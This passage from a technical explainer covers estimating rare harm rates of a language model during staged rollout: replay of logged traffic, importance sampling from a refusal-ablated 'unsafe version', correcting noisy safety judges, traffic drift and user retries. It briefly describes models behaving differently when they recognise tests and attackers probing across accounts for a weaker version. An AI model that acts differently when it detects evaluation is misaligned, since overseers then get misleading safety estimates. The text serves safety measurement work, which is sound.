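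A developer can run the same check before a release by replaying the current model on its own traffic. A gap between the replayed and live rates suggests that the candidate's interval is too narrow. The developer can also use past errors to estimate how much to widen it. For GPT-5.4, tripling every upper limit would have covered every live rate except the one for calculator hacking, but that factor is easy to choose with hindsight.

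Replay can also uncover harms that old outputs don't contain. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before that release.

### What replay leaves out

The independence from the router holds for single requests, but in a longer conversation the candidate has to continue from an older version's replies and the user's responses to them. If the router chose that version, its past choices affect the text the candidate continues. Replaying only opening messages avoids this but ignores later turns. Williams and colleagues kept the old replies and generated one new one. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. A replay also can't show how users would change their requests once they knew the new model.

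A log meant for replay has to store more than the user's message, because the candidate must receive everything that the live system would have given it. Jin and Syrgkanis point out that prompts, retrieved documents and records of tool use can often be stored as fixed inputs, so that the only randomness left is the model's own.

Stored records are not enough when the candidate takes actions of its own, and a test on live systems could let it delete files or leak data. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Without extra information the imitation was poor, and a second model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code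 as it stood then, past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. Sessions that look real could still give inaccurate harm rates, but GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates in simulated sessions were also close to those in real ones.

A model might behave better if it recognises a test. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of traditional evaluations.

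Privacy rules limit which requests a developer can replay. The main OpenAI study used only conversations from people who allow their data to improve models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. The binomial interval then applies only to the remaining traffic. If 30% of requests could not be replayed and had twice the harm rate of the rest, a rate of 0.2% in the replayed traffic would correspond to 0.26% overall.

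Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead, but this is less accurate. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's recent traffic.

### Estimating very rare harms during replay

Even 200,000 replays reveal little about a harm that occurs once in a million answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of answers needed for each request by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They then weight each harmful answer by

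(candidate's probability of writing it) / (unsafe version's probability of writing it)

The average weight over all the sampled answers, with safe ones counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's harm probability for that request. Suppose the candidate answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version does so 20% of the time. If the two write the same harmful answers in the same proportions, every harmful answer gets a weight of 0.0005. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the candidate instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

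These are the same ratios that failed on old outputs, but here the developer can design the model in the denominator. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the candidate by partly removing the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing a request. They mix the candidate's probabilities into the unsafe version's at each token, so that it can still write anything the candidate can. The unsafe version writes only the opening of the answer, and the candidate writes the rest, where the ratio for each token is exactly 1. In the lognormal approximation, with a deviation of 0.2 per token, switching to the candidate after 25 tokens of a 300-token answer reduces the loss of sample from 160,000-fold to less than threefold.

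They tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five open models, comparing 1,000 weighted samples per request with 10,000 direct ones. The estimates generally agreed, and across their experiments the weighted method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The direct samples also showed that testing one answer per request can mislead. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but when it sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

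The comparison is least informative for the rarest harms, because at a probability of 1 in 10,000, direct sampling finds nothing in 37% of cases, and Angell and colleagues left out requests for which it found nothing. They also didn't test reasoning models or conversations with several turns. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has but most outside auditors lack. If the unsafe version almost never produces a kind of harm that the candidate does, a sample of 500 will miss it, as the old log would.

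A precise estimate of one request's risk is little help in predicting another's. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests, and one rewording raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. Estimating the overall harm rate therefore still requires a random sample of many requests. The developer can average the weighted estimates across the sample and calculate the standard error from their spread. If one request in a hundred carries a 20% risk, even knowing each sampled request's risk exactly would reduce the variance only fivefold compared with using one answer per request, because the sample may still contain too many or too few risky requests.

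Oversampling the requests most likely to cause trouble, and correcting for it with weights, can save many more replays, as Williams and colleagues suggest. If a classifier could identify the risky 1% of requests, and a large log established their share of traffic precisely, using half of the replays on them would reduce the variance about 60-fold. The estimate would remain unbiased even if the classifier missed some risky requests, because the other half of the replays would still sample them at random.

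## What if labels are wrong, traffic shifts or users react?

A confidence interval can have exactly 95% coverage of a number that isn't the harm rate. The methods described so far centre the interval on the average score, which equals the harm rate only if the labels are right, the stream of requests doesn't change, and routing one request doesn't affect the others.

### Most flags can be false alarms

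Suppose an automatic classifier catches 90% of harmful outputs (its *sensitivity*) and clears 99.5% of safe ones (its *specificity*). If the candidate's true harm rate is 0.2%, the labelled rate is

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.005 × 99.8% = 0.68%

About 73% of the flagged outputs are safe. With traffic shares of 10% and then 2% over 100,000 requests, a standardised 95% interval would typically run from 0.46% to 0.90%. This is a good interval for the labelled rate, but its centre is about four standard errors above the true rate, and more traffic would only narrow it around 0.68%. False alarms also hide differences between versions. An older version with a true rate of 0.1% would have a labelled rate of 0.59%, so a candidate twice as harmful would look only 15% worse.

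Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. Over 10,000 repetitions, intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few values where the two kinds of error cancelled. Landesberg and Narayan also found this failure with real models, where uncorrected intervals contained the true value in none of 50 runs.

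Judges differ in whether they mostly miss harms or mostly raise false alarms. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators on 93% of 200 responses, and 13 of its 14 errors were missed harms. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge agreed with humans on 91% of 500 responses, but it made 43 false alarms and only 3 misses. The false alarms came from 314 safe responses, and at that rate the judge would flag about 14% of ordinary traffic.

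### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows both error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the harm rate from the labelled rate r:

θ = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.00679 − 0.005)/0.895, or 0.2%. The developer can apply the same correction to both ends of the interval. The corrected interval is about twice as wide as one from perfect labels, because the false alarms add noise.

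When a harm is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity, the share of safe outputs the classifier clears, can greatly change the corrected rate. If the developer assumes 99.5% and the true figure is 99.6%, the corrected rate is 0.09%. If the true figure is 99.7%, the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction to estimate how often review comments on scientific papers overlap, and replaced negative results with zero. If the developer did the same with a harm rate, a small error in the specificity would lead them to report no harm at all.

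Developers have to estimate the error rates from outputs that humans have also labelled, and Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the interval. If humans label m₀ safe and m₁ harmful outputs, and the classifier alone labels n others, the variance of the corrected rate is about

[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² · spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² · sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / (sens + spec − 1)²

The middle term dominates when harm is rare. Even after humans have checked 2,000 safe outputs, the specificity estimate has a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, nearly as large as the harm rate.

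Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the human labels between safe and harmful outputs. In this example the rule gives about 33 safe outputs for each harmful one, but the best ratio under their variance formula is near 117. The rule is based on the assumption that the labelled rate is close to the true rate, and here the labelled rate is more than three times as high. Their intervals had close to 95% coverage in the simulations, but the lowest nonzero true rate they tried was 5%.

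### A random sample for human reviewers

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the classifier's average error without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. Humans label a random sample of the candidate's outputs, and the classifier labels all of them. The estimate is

human harm rate in the sample + λ · (flag rate outside the sample − flag rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 ignores the classifier. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance for every λ and the value that minimises it. Applied to the example, with 20,000 human labels and far more classifier labels, their formulas give these standard errors:

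| Method | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correction with estimated error rates | 0.057 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.051 |
| Human labels alone | 0.032 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.26 | 0.028 |

The plain version is worse than ignoring the classifier, because it counts every flag as one harmful output when only about a quarter of the flags are right. The best λ counts each flag as about a quarter of a harmful output, but the variance is still only 24% lower than with human labels alone, so a classifier this good replaces few human labels. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, where human labels alone were more precise than their correction for all seven judges they tested. At a harm rate of 0.2% and a sensitivity of 90%, their correction would be more precise than human labels alone only if the specificity were above about 99.86%.

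An adaptive log can carry the human sample inside the scores. After the candidate answers, the developer sends the output to a human with a known probability ρ, and replaces the label Y in the score with

g + 1[human checked] · (Y − g)/ρ

Here g is the predicted chance that a human would call the output harmful, given the classifier's verdict. The developer fits g on past records only. Like the doubly robust score, this expression has the right mean even if g is badly wrong, and the observed spread of the scores now includes the uncertainty from the human sample. However, the weights are larger. If the candidate answers 10% of requests and humans check 10% of its answers, the two weights multiply to 100.

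Humans need to keep labelling samples throughout the rollout. Suppose they stop and the harm rate then doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 0.26 would give 0.25%, because it assumes a flag is as likely to be right as before. The plain version would give 0.38%. The correction for sensitivity and specificity would still average 0.4%, because it assumes only that the classifier treats harmful and safe outputs as it did before. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, despite its larger variance.

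### Which outputs should humans check?

A classifier's error rates measured on an older version may not apply to the candidate. Suppose the older version has a harm rate of 0.2% and the classifier clears 99.5% of its safe outputs. The candidate has a harm rate of 0.3%, but its style triggers fewer false alarms, so the classifier clears 99.8% of its safe outputs. The classifier then labels 0.68% of the older version's outputs as harmful and 0.47% of the candidate's, which makes the candidate look safer even though it is more harmful. Correcting the candidate's rate with the older version's error rates would give a negative number.

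*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy depends on the model being judged. It compared four safety judges with human labels on outputs from four models under attack. On responses to direct harmful requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma 27B, in a set where half the outputs were harmful. Those figures are too pessimistic for ordinary traffic because another judge had already flagged every output in the set.

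Landesberg and Narayan test for such differences by labelling a small sample from each version and checking whether the calibrated judge's average error is zero. Three of their four new configurations passed. The deliberately unhelpful one failed, with calibrated scores that were too high by 0.31 on average. Passing is weak evidence when the harm is rare, because even with 1,000 human labels, the example classifier's average error has a standard error of 0.23 percentage points, more than the whole harm rate.

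Many companies send only flagged outputs to human reviewers. This removes the false alarms but leaves every miss uncounted, so the estimate in the example would be 0.18%. With a sensitivity of 50% it would be 0.1%, and the reviewed outputs would not show how many harms were missed. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, annotators also saw only flagged outputs, and they judged 1,437 of 6,642 to be harmful. (The text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The study corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of flags that were right, which cannot add back harms that the judge missed.

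The remedy is for reviewers to check every flagged answer and a random share of the rest. If the candidate gives 30,000 answers, the classifier flags about 204, of which 54 are harmful, and misses 6 other harmful answers. Checking all the flagged answers and a tenth of the others takes about 3,200 human labels. Each harm found in that tenth counts as ten. Leaving routing weights aside, the standard error is 0.036 percentage points, compared with 0.079 if the same number of labels were spread at random. But about 55% of the time reviewers would find no missed harm, and a normal interval would then not account for misses. If they find none in the 2,980 unflagged answers they check, the exact upper bound on missed harm is 0.10 percentage points, half the true harm rate.

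A classifier that judges one answer at a time cannot detect some harms. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reviews test conversations with a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In one scenario, a customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart, then asks to confirm the order anyway. Whether confirming is safe depends on what is in the cart. The system's automatic gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in another.

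Much of that failure came from how the system used its judge. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate responded only to crashes and fixed rules, and flagged nothing. When the gate would miss every harm, no correction can recover the harm rate from a labelled rate of zero, because the formula divides zero by zero.

### Which average does the interval cover when traffic drifts?

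Suppose the candidate's harm rate is 0.1% in the first half of the rollout and 0.3% in the second, perhaps because users have found a new way to provoke it. Write θₜ for the rate at request t. Each score is still right on average for its own moment, but a weighted estimate centres on a weighted average of the rates. For weights of 1/σₜ, that is

Σ(θₜ/σₜ) / Σ(1/σₜ)

With inverse-propensity scores, the weights are 10 in the first half and 12.9 in the second if the candidate's share rises to 50%, or 10 and 2.6 if it falls to 2%. The router's reaction therefore changes what the interval is about:

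| Estimate | Centre if the share rises | Centre if the share falls |
|---|---|---|
| Scores weighted equally | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Scores weighted by √π | 0.24% | 0.16% |
| Scores weighted by 1/σ | 0.21% | 0.14% |
| Harmful outputs per answer | 0.27% | 0.13% |

Weights of 1/σ are larger for periods when the candidate had a large share. They are also larger for periods with little harm, because σ grows with the harm rate. After a cut in the candidate's share, both effects lower the estimate. In a log of 10 million requests, the interval would be 0.14% plus or minus 0.01 percentage points, far below the average rate of 0.2%.

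Drift can also make identical versions look different. If the older version had the same rates as the candidate and the candidate's share rose to 50%, the raw rate would be 0.17% for the older version and 0.27% for the candidate, because a larger share of the candidate's requests came from the bad period.

Equal weights keep the estimate centred on the average over the rollout, but the interval is wider and has the uneven coverage described earlier. For daily monitoring, Waudby-Smith and colleagues give confidence sequences for the running average that allow the rate to drift in any way. Their betting sequence for a constant rate is narrower, but in their simulation it missed the running average after the rate changed abruptly.

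None of these averages predicts next month's harm rate. If conditions stay as they were in the second half, a full release would have a harm rate of 0.3%. A developer can estimate the second half separately, but the 95% interval would be about ±0.07 percentage points if the router raised the candidate's traffic share and ±0.34 if the router cut it. After a cut, the developer could barely tell from the log that the candidate has become more harmful.

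### When one answer changes the next request

The earlier proof that the scores are unbiased has two steps. It shows that the expected score for a given request X is p(X), then that the average of p(X) over incoming requests is θ. The router's random draw guarantees the first step whatever users do. The second step fails if earlier routing affects which requests arrive, because the logged requests then differ from those the candidate would face if it served everyone.

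Waudby-Smith and colleagues explicitly assume that a new request may depend on earlier requests, but not on which versions answered them or how well. If that assumption fails, their intervals still cover the candidate's average risk, but only for the traffic that this particular routing produced.

Users often react to answers. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat. About 27% were new attempts at an earlier request with feedback added, and another 5% repeated a request without adding anything. In the pilot of *MonitrLLM* (2026), which collected people's reports on their own conversations, 61.5% of conversations had a follow-up. Participants reported a failure in 30% of those, compared with 12% of conversations with a single exchange.

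There is less evidence on retries after refusals, which matter most for safety. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS, another collection of real conversations, and under 1% in WildChat. Refusals were about as common where users gave feedback as elsewhere. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student who asked ChatGPT to answer a job-interview question as the applicant. ChatGPT refused, so the student asked for advice on how to answer, and then got a sample answer too. Other students did not reword their requests after a refusal.

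Even a few retries can badly distort the estimate when harm is rare. Suppose one first-time request in 100 asks for something dangerous. The older version always complies, so the user doesn't retry. The candidate always refuses the first request, the user rewords it once, and the candidate complies with 20% of the reworded requests it receives. If the candidate served everyone, 100 first-time requests would lead to one retry and 0.2 harmful outputs, so the harm rate would be about 0.2%. If the candidate serves only 10% of requests, they lead to 0.1 retries, and the scores average about 0.02%. The estimate is a tenth of the true rate because the older version satisfies most of the users who would have retried after the candidate refused.

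Attackers who probe for the weaker version can push the estimate the other way. Suppose that for every 10,000 other requests, one attacker arrives with a prompt that always works on the candidate and never on the older version, and resends it until it works. If the candidate served everyone, one attempt would be enough and the harm rate would be 0.01%. At a 10% share, the attacker needs ten attempts on average, and the candidate would fail on every one of them, so the estimate centres on about 0.1%. At a 2% share, the attacker needs 50 attempts on average, and the estimate centres on about 0.5%. Cutting the share from 10% to 2% would therefore make the candidate look five times as harmful, and the router might cut the share again, even though every attacker would still get the harmful output eventually.

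In *Learning to Route and Schedule LLMs from User Retrials*, Bae, Son and Lee (2026) designed a router that counts a user's retry as a sign of dissatisfaction and learns to avoid the versions that cause it. A correct refusal that makes someone try again would count against the version that refused, so this router could shift dangerous requests towards the version most likely to answer them.

How often this happens in practice is unknown, because Bae and colleagues found no public logs from services that run several models. They inferred retries in WildChat by linking conversations that came from the same address and opened with identical or nearly identical prompts. Most conversations had no retry by this rule, but it would miss many people who reworded a refused request.

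If the router randomly picks a version for each message, the candidate has to continue from older versions' replies, as in replay. A harm that builds up over three of the candidate's own replies will rarely appear, because at a 10% share the candidate writes all three replies in only one of every 1,000 three-reply conversations.

### Randomising by user or conversation

To restore the second step of the proof, the developer can draw a version once for each user, at the first request, and keep it for the whole rollout. Each user's retries then go to the version that prompted them. Let R be the number of requests a user makes and H the number of harmful outputs they receive. Both can depend on the version, so the harm rate is a ratio of totals, and the error for one user is

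1[user assigned to the candidate] · (H − θR) / π

The router can still adapt by changing π for new users, as long as it keeps each existing user on the same model. If users don't affect one another, each user's error has mean zero given all users who first arrived earlier. The earlier methods then apply with users in place of requests.

The price is a smaller effective sample. If each user makes k requests, and two labels from the same user have correlation c, the variance grows by a factor of about

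1 + (k − 1) · c

Suppose 1% of users have a 20% risk of an unsafe answer on each request, the rest have none, and everyone makes 50 requests. The correlation between outcomes from the same user is then about 0.2, which multiplies the number of requests needed by nearly 11. For a half-width of half the harm rate, the candidate must answer about 83,000 requests instead of the 7,700 calculated earlier. Each risky user produces about ten harmful outputs, so the earlier requirement of fifteen harmful outputs becomes a requirement of about seventeen risky users.

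Drawing separately for each request would need only about 15,000 candidate answers here, but retries and probing could then distort the estimate. The usual standard error would also be too small, because it treats requests from the same user as independent. At a 10% share, the true variance is about twice the usual figure, so nominal 95% intervals would cover the true rate about 84% of the time even if no user reacted.

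*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled whole papers instead of single pairs of comments to account for a similar grouping, and redrew the judge's error rates each time. The resulting intervals allow for both the grouping and the labelling errors. A developer could resample whole users if the candidate's share of traffic stayed fixed. With an adaptive router, resampling users would not reproduce the router's reactions, so it is safer to add up the errors user by user.

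Randomising by conversation is a compromise that adds less variance. Conversations in WildChat average 2.54 turns, so with the same correlation of 0.2, grouping the labels by conversation raises the variance by only about 30%. If the same person starts many conversations, the analyst still has to group the errors by user. Each conversation stays with one version, but a user who gets a refusal can open a new conversation and may get a different version.

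Randomising by user has a similar gap, because attackers can open several accounts and share what works. If 10% of accounts are assigned to the candidate, someone with 20 accounts has an 88% chance of reaching it through at least one of them. If that person publishes a working prompt, it changes what other users send, including those assigned to the older version. A developer could assign whole organisations or countries to one version instead, which would contain more of this spread but leave far fewer independent units to compute an interval from.
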